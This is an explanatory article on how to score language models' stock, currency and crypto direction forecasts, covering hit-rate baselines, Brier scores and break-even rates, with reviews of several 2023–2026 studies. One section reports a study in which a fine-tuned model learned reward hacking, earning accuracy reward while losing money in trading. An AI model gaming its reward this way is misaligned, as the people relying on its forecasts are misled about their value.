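The model was right on 445 + 105 = 550 days, a hit rate of 55%. Of the five points above 50%, 2.4 came from predicting "up" often in a rising market. The Pesaran–Timmermann statistic, which accounts for this, is 2.06. Testing against 50% instead gives 3.2 standard errors, which overstates the evidence of skill.

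The test can't evaluate a model that always predicts "up", because the model's hit rate equals P* and the formula's denominator is zero. The manual for *dac_test*, a version of the test in the R package tstests, warns that it won't work with constant forecasts. A model that predicts "up" 98% of the time is nearly as hard to evaluate, since the result depends on a few "down" forecasts. The formula also assumes independent forecasts, so it tends to overstate the evidence from many stock forecasts made on the same day.

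### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of two hit rates, one for the days when the market rose and one for the days when it fell. In the table above, the model correctly predicted 445 of 540 rises (82.4%) and 105 of 460 falls (22.8%), so its balanced accuracy is 52.6%. Always predicting a rise scores exactly 50% in any market, because it gets every rise right and every fall wrong. Balanced accuracy is therefore useful for comparing a model's results in years with very different base rates, such as 2019 and 2022.

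It also has a basis in the economics of forecasting. *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) describes a test by the economists Roy Henriksson and Robert Merton in which a direction forecast has value if those two hit rates add up to more than 1, which is the same as a balanced accuracy above 50%.

The two separate hit rates are worth reporting alongside the average. This model missed 77% of falls, which would matter to a trader who wants a warning of them, but the overall hit rate of 55% doesn't show this.

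### Scoring stated probabilities

If a model states probabilities, a hit rate wastes most of the information in them. It treats "51% likely to rise" and "95% likely to rise" as the same forecast. The Brier score keeps the difference:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability of a rise and o is 1 if the price rose and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who always states the base rate b scores b × (1 − b), which is 0.2484 for a market that rises on 54% of days.

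Now take a model that says "90% likely to rise" every day in that market. Its hit rate is 54%, the same as for a model that says "54%" every day, but its Brier score is

0.54 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.46 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.378,

which is far worse than always saying 50%. A standard way of splitting the score, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, shows why:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

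Reliability is the squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the event happened, here (0.90 − 0.54)² = 0.1296. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate days with a high chance of a rise from days with a low one, so a forecaster who gives the same probability every day has none. Uncertainty, here 0.2484, comes from the market itself. A user can correct this model's poor reliability by treating its "90%" as 54%, but no adjustment of this kind will create resolution.

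*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi, compares tests with different base rates by measuring how much a model improves on a forecaster who always states the base rate. This measure, the Brier skill score, is 1 − (model's score ÷ base-rate score), so it is positive if the model did better than the base rate and negative if it did worse. Papers may use different versions of the Brier score itself. The version in Diebold and Lopez doubles every score, so always saying 50% gives 0.50 rather than 0.25.

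Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, applied this comparison to 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They gave six models only the question, with no news or prices. On questions settled from June 30, 2025 onwards, always stating the base rate would have scored 0.216. Four older Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which gives skill scores of 11% to 15%. The larger of two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family scored 0.210, too close to the base rate's score to tell apart, and the smaller scored 0.234, clearly worse than the base rate.

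Li and colleagues label these questions "post-cutoff", but the latest cutoff they list is January 2026, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that model's training data could have included some of the answers. Memory is less likely to explain the score of Claude Opus 4.1, which was the best of the four models and had the earliest cutoff, March 2025.

These questions covered sport, weather, politics and other topics. Daily market direction leaves much less room for improvement. A forecaster who could sort days perfectly into two equal groups, one with a 59% chance of a rise and the other with 49%, would be impressively skilled but would lower the Brier score only from 0.2484 to 0.2459, a skill score of 1%. A Brier score of 0.19 for this kind of forecast would suggest a leak in the test rather than skill.

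### "Hold" answers and missing forecasts

A language model often declines to pick a direction. It may answer "hold" or "neutral", or write something the scoring program can't read. If the evaluator drops those answers, the hit rate covers only the remaining days.

Suppose a model answers "hold" on 200 of 250 trading days and is right on 30 of the other 50. The developer can truthfully advertise a 60% hit rate. If the market rose on 54% of those 50 days, always answering "up" would have been right on 27 of them, so the model made three more correct forecasts in a year than that baseline. If the market also rose on 54% of the other 200 days, a user who followed the model when it gave a direction and assumed "up" otherwise would have been right on about 55% of all 250 days.

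Declining to forecast can be a skill, since a model that abstains when it has little basis for a forecast is more useful than one that guesses. Evaluators therefore shouldn't count every "hold" as wrong, but they should report the share of days with a forecast and calculate the baseline on those days. If a model is right on 60% of the 50 days it forecasts, but the market rose on 62% of those days, the model did worse than always predicting "up".

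Scoring also needs to account for missing answers. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had valid answers for only 1,152 of the later questions, compared with 1,502 for some other models. The researchers recalculated its baseline on the questions it had answered, and compared pairs of models only on questions that both had answered.

If probabilities are available, the evaluator can treat each "hold" as a forecast of the base rate known at the time. The model then gains or loses almost nothing on days when it declined to predict a direction.

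Another approach is to treat "hold" as a forecast that the price will barely move. *Trading-R1* (2025), which describes a language model trained to trade stocks, does this in its training rewards. It subtracts the market's return from the stock's return and rewards "hold" only if the difference falls inside a neutral band. Outside the band, "hold" loses points, so the model can't score well by always answering "hold" when prices move.

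Adding a "hold" band for small moves turns the forecast into a choice among three outcomes, so the chance hit rate has three terms instead of two. If 40% of days are up, 25% flat and 35% down, and a model forecasts these on 60%, 30% and 10% of days, its chance hit rate is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 35%. A 45% hit rate would then be very good. Pesaran and Timmermann designed their test to cover three-way forecasts like this, and applied it to a three-way survey of demand among French manufacturers. The evaluator must fix the width of the band before seeing results, because a wide enough band makes "hold" the right answer almost every day.

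### The break-even hit rate

A model can pass all these tests and still lose money, because none of them takes account of how far prices move. Let h be the hit rate, W the average gain on a winning trade and L the average loss on a losing one, both after costs and with L written as a positive number. The average return per trade is

h × W − (1 − h) × L.

Setting this to zero and solving for h gives the break-even hit rate:

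h = L ÷ (W + L).

With average gains of 1% and average losses of 1.5%, a trader must be right 60% of the time to break even. If the sizes are reversed, 40% is enough.

Trading costs raise the break-even hit rate because they shrink every gain and enlarge every loss. If each trade wins or loses exactly 1% before costs, the break-even hit rate is 50%. With a cost of 0.1% per trade, gains shrink to 0.9% and losses grow to 1.1%, so the break-even hit rate rises to 55%. That is higher than the hit rate from always predicting "up" over most long periods.

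Diebold and Lopez warn that beating the hit rate expected by chance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable strategy. Trading costs can exceed the gains from a real forecasting advantage, and a forecaster with a poor hit rate can make a large profit if the correct calls fall on the big moves. Moosa and Vaz (2015) reach the same conclusion for individual currency trades in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*.

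A 1991 study by Gordon Leitch and Ernest Tanner found that the profits from economic forecasts were more closely related to getting the direction right than to having small errors, according to The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*. A hit rate is therefore a better guide to profit than a model's average error, but the sizes of gains and losses need to be reported with it.

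### Four agents with different break-even rates

A trade log from Hygentra, which is developing a platform for AI trading agents, shows how much break-even rates can differ. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,627 positions that four of the company's agents opened and closed between February 12 and August 27, 2026. The researchers all work for Hygentra, so the company is reporting on its own product, but it has published the trade data so that others can repeat the calculations.

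Each agent's prompt sets out a trading strategy and rules on risk. The model chooses the asset, the direction, a stop (the price at which to exit at a loss) and a target (the price at which to exit at a profit). Six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Ether, account for 89% of the positions. Hygentra simulated 2,144 positions using live prices and placed real orders for the other 483, all from July 21 onwards. The returns include an assumed fee of 0.09% per completed trade.

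| Agent and strategy | Positions | Hit rate | Average win | Average loss | Break-even hit rate | Average return per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, reversal | 178 | 55.1% | 5.02% | 4.30% | 46.1% | +0.836% |
| Agent-4, trend-following | 593 | 50.8% | 1.20% | 1.11% | 48.0% | +0.062% |
| Agent-3, breakout | 349 | 42.7% | 1.67% | 1.20% | 41.7% | +0.028% |
| Agent-1, momentum | 1,507 | 42.5% | 1.14% | 0.92% | 44.6% | −0.043% |

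Agent-2 beat its break-even rate by 9.0 points and made money, while Agent-1 fell 2.1 points short and lost money. Agent-3 and Agent-1 had almost identical hit rates, both well below 50%, but Agent-3 came out slightly ahead because its wins were larger relative to its losses.

A "hit" in this log is a trade that closed at a profit after fees, which isn't quite the same as a correct direction forecast. The hit rate also depends on where the agent puts its stop and target. If a price moves at random, it will reach a target 2.5% away before a stop 1% away only about 29% of the time. A trader with those settings would have a low hit rate without being bad at forecasting. The agents had higher hit rates than that, partly because they also took profits early and moved their stops as prices changed. These figures can't be compared with the hit rate of a model that forecasts whether the S&P 500 will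 close higher tomorrow.

Naja and colleagues correctly conclude that profitability tracked the margin between an agent's hit rate and its break-even rate, but this is largely a matter of arithmetic. The average return per trade equals (W + L) × (hit rate − break-even rate), so an agent must have made money if its hit rate was above its break-even rate and lost money if it was below. The log therefore illustrates the formula but isn't independent evidence for it.

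Agent-1 also lost money only because of the fee. Its trades gained an average of 0.047% before the 0.09% fee and lost 0.043% after it. Agent-3's profit would disappear if each trade cost another 0.03%. The log leaves out funding costs, the regular payments between holders of these contracts, which alone might make that much difference.

Agent-3's profit also depends on trades affected by a configuration change, which stopped the software from carrying out stops and targets from August 13 to 25. Without the 30 affected trades, Agent-3's returns add up to a small loss. Agent-2 is profitable either way, but 76% of its positions were bets on a fall, in a period when Bitcoin at one point dropped 29%. The log's figures also don't measure what an account would have earned, because about 89% of the entries don't record position size.

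A 2025 contest on a cryptocurrency exchange produced still lower hit rates. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, all six language models won between 25% and 30% of their trades, but two finished with a profit. To profit at those win rates, a model must make at least 2.3 times as much on its average winning trade as it loses on its average losing trade. Conversely, in an experiment by Bell, Haghani and White (2026), *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, a version of Google's Gemini was right 55.3% of the time but lost money by betting too much.

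### More accurate but less profitable

Training a model to improve its hit rate can reduce its profits. In *The Losing Winner*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to forecast Bitcoin. The model used daily prices, trading volume and technical indicators to label the next day as bullish, bearish or "consolidation", meaning little movement.

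The training had two stages. The model first learned from past days with the correct label attached. It then made its own predictions and received a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for using the right format. After training, it labelled days significantly more accurately than the original model but earned a lower cumulative return in simulated trading. This shortfall against the original model is the central result of *An LLM Agent That Predicts the Market but Loses Money*, although the title refers to losing money.

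Jang and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward. A correct label earned 1 whether Bitcoin moved a little or a lot, so the reward did not train the model to account for the size of a move or the risk of a large loss. They call this reward hacking, which means that a model learns to earn reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

Training a model with a reward for each correct direction can favour forecasts that lose money over forecasts that make money. Suppose Bitcoin rises 0.5% on each of nine days and falls 6% on the tenth. A model that says "up" every day gets nine rewards out of ten, but a trader who follows it loses about 1.5%. Another model predicts only five of the nine rises but also predicts the fall, so it gets six rewards. A trader who follows it, buying on "up" and selling short on "down", gains about 6.5%.

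The explanation is plausible, but the experiment covers one small model and one asset, and a few large moves in Bitcoin can determine which of two strategies earns more. The result is good evidence that more accurate forecasts don't always earn more, though it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

Rewarding profit instead can also cause problems. *Trade-R1* (2026) warns that a model trained only on realised profit may learn to exploit volatility rather than reason well, since a reckless bet that happens to pay off earns a large reward. The paper extends this criticism to *Trading-R1*, even though that system's reward accounts for the size of the move and penalises calls in the wrong direction.

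### The order of calculation

Someone evaluating a forecaster should calculate the scores in this order, because each step uses numbers from the ones before it.

1. Before looking at any results, write down the target, the time period, and the rules for "hold" and unreadable answers. Then report the share of cases in which the model gave a direction.
2. For each asset, count the four combinations of forecast and outcome, as in the table of 1,000 days above. These give the hit rate, the base rate and the share of "up" forecasts.
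3. Calculate P* and compare the hit rate with both P* and the base rate. Add balanced accuracy and the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic, and check whether there are enough independent forecasts for the statistic to mean anything.
4. If the model stated probabilities, compare its Brier score with b × (1 − b), and check whether its "70%" forecasts came true about 70% of the time.
5. Work out the average win and the average loss after realistic costs, then the break-even hit rate. If the model clears this but not the baselines in step 3, look at its largest wins first, since a few lucky trades or a steady bet on a rising market could account for the whole profit.

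## How often language models have called the direction correctly

Published hit rates for language models range from 42% to 93%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers defined a hit, and most of the studies omit the baseline that the hit rate has to beat.

### ChatGPT and headlines

The claim that ChatGPT can predict share prices goes back largely to *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, which Lopez-Lira and Tang first released in April 2023. They have revised it several times since, most recently in October 2025, and *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) lists it as forthcoming in the *Journal of Financial Economics*.

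That version covers 159,137 headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all published after the September 2021 knowledge cutoff of the GPT-4 version used. For each headline, GPT-4 could answer "yes" if it was good for the company's share price in the short term, "no" if it was bad, or "unknown". Each day, a simulated portfolio bought the stocks with good headlines and sold short those with bad ones.

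The best-known result is GPT-4's hit rate of 93.3% for overnight news. It is based on the portfolio's return from the close before the news to the next morning's open, which nobody could have earned by trading on the news. GPT-4 showed a real ability to judge headlines much as investors did, but it was not making a forecast.

The 93.3% is also a share of days, not of headlines. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 independent calls a day, each with a 55% chance of being right, and every stock moves by the same amount. A portfolio based on those calls makes money when more than 50 are right, which happens on about 82% of days. The study had nearly 200 overnight headlines per trading day, so GPT-4 could have reached 93.3% while misjudging many stocks.

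The figures relevant to a trader are much lower. A portfolio of stocks bought and sold short at the first market open after overnight news, with positions closed at the end of that day, made money on 58% of days. For news released during trading hours, the figure was 55%. The overnight-news strategy gained an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, with 0.26 percentage points of that coming from the short sales. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could profit from it.

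Prices kept drifting in the direction GPT-4 had indicated after some types of news, including insiders' share dealings and companies' appearances at specialist conferences, but drifted very little after earnings reports and clinical trial results. This fits the efficient-market argument, since earnings reports are the news most investors wait for.

The strategy's performance declined steadily over the sample. The last column shows the share of days with a gain that each Sharpe ratio implies, assuming daily returns follow a bell curve.

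| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs | Implied share of days with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 66% |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 59% |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 56% |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 53% |

The study used the same fixed version of GPT-4 throughout, so changes to the model can't explain the decline. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors were adopting language models and trading the same signals sooner. They call the evidence suggestive, which seems right because the first row covers only three months and market conditions also changed. Lopez-Lira told i3 Invest in *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage* that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

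A stricter test on 2026 data found little predictive power. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi and Parvini (2026) trained a language model to turn news about S&P 500 companies into probabilities. They fixed their analysis plan in advance and looked at the results for January to July 2026 only once. They calculated the correlation between the model's forecasts and the stocks' returns for each day. It averaged 0.055 and 0.065 in the two quarters they had used to choose the model, but 0.020 in the final test, with a t-statistic of 1.7.

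If the data follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.020 corresponds to a hit rate of about 50.6% on whether a stock will do better or worse than average, compared with about 52% for the two earlier quarters. If Dehkordi and Parvini had stopped after those two quarters, they would have reported a signal about three times as strong.

### A ten-month live test in Spain

The most informative live test comes from *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* by Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity which of the 35 stocks in Spain's Ibex 35 index would beat the index over the coming month. They started a new conversation each time and used whatever versions were available. The chatbots could search the web, and they scored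 each stock from 0 to 1.

The researchers compared three ways of asking:

- The simple prompt asked for the scores and left the method to the model.
- The structured prompt prescribed twelve measures and their weights, including the price-to-earnings ratio, revenue growth, recent price momentum and the tone of the news.
- In the third version, which the paper calls chain-of-thought, a person reviewed the structured answers and had the model correct its mistakes.

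The four chatbots' average hit rate was 55.4% with simple prompts, 57.9% with structured prompts and 57.1% with human correction. Each chatbot's hit rate for each prompt is based on 350 forecasts (35 stocks in each of ten months).

The researchers also simulated buying the five stocks with the highest scores each month and selling short the five with the lowest. The excess returns below are average monthly returns minus the index's return.

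| Chatbot | Simple: hit rate | Simple: excess return | Structured: hit rate | Structured: excess return | Corrected: hit rate | Corrected: excess return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.9% | −0.72% | 56.9% | 1.5% | 54.3% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek | 54.9% | 0.69% | 56.9% | 2.4% | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 54.6% | 0.94% | 57.1% | 2.8% | 58.6% | 3.0% |
| Perplexity | 55.1% | 0.50% | 60.9% | 2.3% | 60.6% | 3.5% |
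| Average | 55.4% | 0.35% | 57.9% | 2.24% | 57.1% | 3.04% |

Higher hit rates did not consistently come with higher returns. ChatGPT had the highest hit rate with simple prompts but was the only chatbot to lag the index. Human correction then lowered its hit rate by 2.6 points but doubled its excess return. This can happen because the hit rate counts all 35 stocks equally, while the portfolio holds only ten and gains most from the largest moves.

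#### The missing baseline

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk compare their hit rates only with a random classifier, which they say would be right 50% of the time. They don't report how many stocks beat the index, or how often always predicting the more common outcome would have been right. This matters because the Ibex 35 is weighted by company size, so a few large companies can lift it above most of its members. If 20 of the 35 stocks trailed the index in an average month, always predicting "trail" would have been right 57.1% of the time, the same hit rate as the human-corrected forecasts.

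The paper does allow a partial check, because it also reports F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of a model's "beat" forecasts that were right with the share of actual winners it identified. The researchers calculate the same score for "trail" and average the two. If forecasts and outcomes both split evenly, this average equals the hit rate, and a lower value means that they were lopsided. It follows that the chance hit rate can't have been higher than about

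maximum P* = 1 − (1 − H) ÷ (2 × (1 − F)),

where H is the hit rate and F the average F1 score. For simple prompts, H is 0.554 and F is 0.525, so P* was at most 53.1%. The same calculation gives 53.9% for structured prompts and 52.1% with human correction.

The chatbots therefore beat their chance hit rates by at least two to five points, which suggests that the scores contained some information. They still may not have beaten the base rate, which can be well above P*. Someone with the monthly returns of the 35 stocks could quickly check whether they did.

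#### Other weaknesses

With structured prompts, ChatGPT correctly called the direction of 12 of the 35 stocks in its worst month and 25 in its best. Ten months of results that vary this much contain much less information than 350 independent forecasts would.

The human-corrected version is not a strict live test, because the simple and structured prompts ran on the first trading day but the corrections sometimes took longer. According to the paper, the reviewers used only information from before the cutoff, but they could have known how prices had moved in the meantime. That knowledge may have led them, even unintentionally, to look harder for mistakes in scores that already seemed wrong.

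The excess returns are also hard to interpret. A portfolio with equal long and short positions has little exposure to the market, so subtracting the index's return makes its performance look worse in months when the market rises and better in months when it falls. The paper mentions no trading costs or fees for borrowing the shares sold short.

Some of the scores came from bad analysis. One answer was based on the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, instead of those of Amadeus IT, the Spanish travel-technology company. Another gave every bank the same score of 0.85, and some answers treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, though under the prompt it was supposed to indicate good value. The researchers give no error rates, but they found such mistakes in all four chatbots. Newer versions made fewer, but the researchers still found some in January 2026.

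Giving the chatbots official company filings raised the hit rate for simple prompts from 55.6% to 57.9%. Both figures exclude Gemini, whose free version couldn't read attachments in April 2025. With the other two kinds of prompt, filings reduced the average excess return. The paper reports an improvement after excluding DeepSeek for reading long documents badly, but a user in April 2025 wouldn't have known to exclude it.

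### Higher hit rates on US stocks

Two 2026 papers on US stocks report much higher hit rates, and in both cases the design explains a good deal of the difference.

*PriceSeer* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models about a year of daily prices for 110 stocks from 11 sectors and asked for closing prices 3, 5 and 10 trading days ahead. On average, the models called the direction correctly 60% of the time at three days, 53% at five and 51% at ten.

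All the price histories end on November 7, 2025, so each hit rate describes a single stretch of the market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 70% of stocks at three days and 46% at ten, and DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 69% to 46%. GPT-5 was steadier, with 62%, 57% and 57%. If most of the stocks rose for three days and then fell back, a model that nearly always predicted a rise would have matched the Claude and DeepSeek results without any skill. Liang and colleagues don't report how many stocks rose or how often each model predicted a rise, so this explanation can't be checked.

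*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest hit rates for forecasts of individual share prices. The researchers let models look up prices, indicators and news about S&P 500 companies as of a given date, then asked them to forecast the return over the next 1 to 126 trading days. On 396 cases with dates from May 2025 to June 2026, GPT-5.6 was right about the direction 78.2% of the time, Claude Fable 5 79.4% and GLM-5.3 81.6%. A simple momentum rule was right 60.0% of the time.

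However, the researchers kept a case only if the evidence available on the date supported the move that followed. If two companies reported excellent news and one stock rose while the other fell, they would keep the first and drop the second, so anyone who understood the news would look like a good forecaster. In the last of the three test periods, March to June 2026, only 130 of 412 candidate cases passed this screen. The momentum rule's 60.0% shows how much easier the screen made the task.

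Guo and colleagues disclose this, and they also tested the models on all 412 candidates. For the full set, they report only a score that combines whether the direction was right with how close the forecast was to the size of the actual move. GPT-5.6 scored 26.6, Claude Fable 5 scored 25.3 and GLM-5.3 scored 19.3, all below the momentum rule's 28.3.

The three models may also have remembered some of the outcomes. They came out between June and August 2026, late enough for their training data to include some of the test period. Their scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points from the first period to the last, while the momentum rule's score hardly changed. The researchers also trained two smaller models, starting from versions released before the first test date and using no outcomes after 2023. These models' scores fell by only 2 to 3 points. Memory would produce this pattern, but the special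 training could also have made the smaller models steadier.

The larger of the two trained models scored 35.2 on all 412 candidates, well ahead of the momentum rule. This is the paper's best evidence of forecasting skill. On the selected cases, about four-fifths of the model's improvement through training came from better estimates of the size of moves, and only one-fifth came from getting the direction right more often.

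The three large models in the study were also biased toward predicting rises. They predicted a rise in about 70% of cases, while 51% of the stocks rose. Training reduced the share of predicted rises to 54% for the larger model.

### Trading on the next day's front page

In the Crystal Ball experiment at the investment firm Elm Wealth, Bell and colleagues gave four language models the news in advance, so the models had to predict only how markets would react. The models read the text of a *Wall Street Journal* front page with all mentions of market moves blacked out. A model shown Wednesday's front page, which reports Tuesday's events, traded at Monday's closing prices and closed its positions at Tuesday's. The models could bet on or against the S&P 500 and 30-year US Treasury bonds, with borrowed money if they wished. Each game had 15 front pages, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, and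 each model played ten games.

| Model | Hit rate, standard version | Hit rate, high-reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| ChatGPT | 54.3% | 62.6% |
| Grok | 48.8% | not available |
| Gemini | 42.3% | 55.3% |

Five very successful professional traders who played an earlier round of the game called the direction about as well as the standard Claude and ChatGPT. More reasoning helped all three models that offered it.

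Bell and colleagues give no baseline, but one can be calculated from the actual returns they publish. Stocks fell on nine of the 15 days and bonds rose on nine. Always betting on falling stocks and rising bonds would have been right on 18 of 30 calls, or 60%, almost the same as standard Claude's hit rate. Nobody could have known in advance to choose that rule, and betting on a rise in both would have been right only half the time. Still, the high-reasoning Claude, at 67.9%, made only about two more correct calls per game than a rule that ignores the news.

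There were also few independent outcomes. Stocks and bonds moved in opposite directions on 13 of the 15 days, so a player who understood that relationship and got one right usually got the other right too. Replaying the same 15 days ten times adds little information, since the models mostly answered the same way each time.

All the days fall within the period covered by the models' training data, so a model might have recognised the news and remembered what the market did. The researchers told the models to use only general knowledge and reasoning, and checked the written reasoning of every model except Grok. This check would catch a model that named the date, but not one whose memory influenced its answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

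Standard Claude's published bets suggest that it wasn't simply recalling the answers. In every game, it bet heavily against stocks on the day they rose 2.70% and heavily in their favor on a day they fell 1.25%. The article doesn't give daily bets for the high-reasoning models, which had the better hit rates.

#### How Gemini lost money

The high-reasoning Gemini was right 55.3% of the time and had an average daily return of 8.3%, yet it finished with an average of $530,322 of its initial $1 million. Its average bet on stocks was 14.6 times its capital, and its daily returns had a standard deviation of 53.3%. Swings that large destroy wealth even when the average return is positive. Someone who gains 50% one day and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero but has lost a quarter of the money. A common approximation is

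compound return ≈ average return − variance ÷ 2,

which for Gemini gives 0.083 − 0.533² ÷ 2, or about −6% a day. Over 15 days, that would eliminate about 60% of the starting capital.

Bell and colleagues then told the high-reasoning models to "read" their book on bet sizing before playing. Gemini cut its average stock bet to 3.3 times its capital and finished with $1.30 million. Its hit rate was 57.9%, almost the same as before.

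The experiment measures how well a model can predict the market's reaction to news that nobody else has yet. Someone forecasting tomorrow's market doesn't have that news. Good models given the next day's front page are right 61% to 68% of the time, so a similar hit rate for daily index forecasts made without it is a reason to check whether future information leaked into the test.

### Judging what news means for a stock

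To predict how the market will react to news, a model must first understand whether the news is good or bad for the company. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (Harris, 2026) tested this understanding separately from price movements. Professional analysts invented 82 plausible events at companies in the semiconductor supply chain and labelled each for novelty, importance and whether it should raise or lower the company's value. An agent received an article about each event, along with five real articles and two older company documents. It could search the web, but it could not remember or look up the answers because the events had never happened.

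The best of the 14 agents, GPT-5.5, agreed with the analysts on the direction in 70.7% of cases. The agents averaged 54.0%, or 57% without one that mostly failed to produce valid answers. These figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss, because "neutral" and "unclear" were also possible answers. Other analysts might have chosen different labels, although Harris accepted a second answer for borderline cases.

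All 14 agents misjudged an article reporting that a company expected first-quarter revenue to be 10% higher than a year earlier. They called it positive, but the figure implied a fall of at least 9% from the previous quarter, although the company had earlier said that revenue would rise. In another case, a company changed its profit-margin target from "around 20%" to "up to 20%", and 11 agents wrongly dismissed the article as old news.

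The analysts designed these cases to be difficult, so the error rate on ordinary headlines is probably lower. But a forecaster has the best chance of being ahead of the market when the news is subtle, and a model that misses the change from "around" to "up to" has no advantage there, even if it reads quickly.

### Indices, currencies and cryptocurrencies

The evidence for other markets is thinner, and much of it doesn't come as a hit rate.

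Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a six-month live test of stock index forecasts in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* Four models with web search estimated 16 US economic statistics, such as inflation and employment, before their official release. The researchers turned each estimate into an implied move in S&P 500 futures, using the market's past reactions to surprises in that statistic. For example, if a model expected higher inflation than economists did, and higher-than-expected inflation had usually pushed stocks down, the implied move was a fall. The researchers then compared the implied move with the actual move from 5 minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it.

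The scale's zero point is the economists' consensus, because a forecast equal to the consensus implies no surprise and therefore no move. GPT-5, the best of the four models, tied with the consensus, so its estimates were as good as those of professional economists but predicted the market's reaction no better than assuming that the index wouldn't move.

Izadyar measured success mainly by the Sharpe ratio of a currency trading strategy, but also found that GPT-4o's judgments predicted later currency moves mostly when the economic news was good for the currency. Bad news caused a stronger immediate reaction, which may have left less movement to predict. Lopez-Lira and Tang found the opposite for stocks, where most of the later drift followed bad news. They attribute this to the cost of selling shares short, which slows the traders who would otherwise push the price down.

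In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label central-bank news and conventional statistical models to make hourly forecasts of the US dollar against the Canadian dollar. They filled in missing weekend prices with the last available one and counted an unchanged price as "not up", which makes 50% too low a baseline for accuracy. The currency market is closed for about 48 of the week's 168 hours, so if the price rises in half of the remaining hours, always forecasting "not up" one hour ahead would be right about 64% of the time. Kodeih and colleagues sensibly compare their forecasts with always predicting the more common class, and also report balanced accuracy.

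*Bitcoin Price Prediction* (2026), a survey of the wider literature on cryptocurrency forecasting, concludes that the vast majority of papers use methods that can't establish whether a model has any predictive ability. One of the most-cited papers, from 2018, reported 52% accuracy on a single test period for a neural network that was not a language model. The survey also criticises testing several models on one period and reporting the best.

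*MAGNET* (2026) reports a hit rate of 54.9% for a set of conventional statistical models, on data that include the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It adds that language models "fail at numerical directional prediction" and are better suited to writing reports. The paper is weak evidence for that conclusion, which may still be right, because the test was internal, the data are proprietary and the language models were scored on different measures. The table below also includes the live figures for Hygentra's cryptocurrency agents, described earlier.

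### Hit rates by target and test

The last column gives the most useful comparison that the researchers reported or that follows from their data. The table omits rta-bench-1's scoring of individual purchases and sales because it measures returns after each trade.

| Study | Target | Horizon | Type of test | Hit rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Lira and Tang | Gain on a portfolio of US stocks, first reaction to overnight news | Previous close to next open | After the cutoff, but impossible to trade | 93.3% of days | None reported |
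| Lopez-Lira and Tang | Gain on the same portfolio after the first reaction | Open to close | Backtest after the cutoff | 58% of days | None reported |
| Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk | Whether an Ibex 35 stock beats the index | One month | Live | 55.4% simple, 57.9% structured, 57.1% human-corrected | Base rate not reported; P* at most 52% to 54% |
| Liang and colleagues | Rise or fall of 110 US stocks | 3, 5 and 10 trading days | Live, from a single date | 60%, 53% and 51% | None reported |
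| Guo and colleagues | Rise or fall of S&P 500 stocks | 1 to 126 trading days | Backtest on cases chosen using the outcome | 78.2% to 81.6% | Momentum rule 60.0% |
| Bell and colleagues, standard models | S&P 500 and 30-year Treasury bonds | One day, with the news already known | Past dates before the cutoff | 42.3% to 60.7% | 60% for always "stocks down, bonds up" |
| Bell and colleagues, high-reasoning models | S&P 500 and 30-year Treasury bonds | One day, with the news already known | Past dates before the cutoff | 55.3% to 67.9% | 60% for always "stocks down, bonds up" |
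| Harris | Analysts' view of which way news should move a stock | None | Invented news, no prices | 54.0% on average, 70.7% at best | None reported |
| Naja and colleagues | Whether a trade, mostly in cryptocurrencies, closes at a profit | Until the agent exits | Live, partly with simulated orders | 42.5% to 55.1% | Break-even rates of 41.7% to 48.0% |

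## What trading results add to the evidence

Trading returns reflect the size of bets, the size of price moves and the cost of trading, none of which a hit rate measures. But they also depend on the agent's exposure to the market, so an agent with worthless forecasts can still make money when the market rises.

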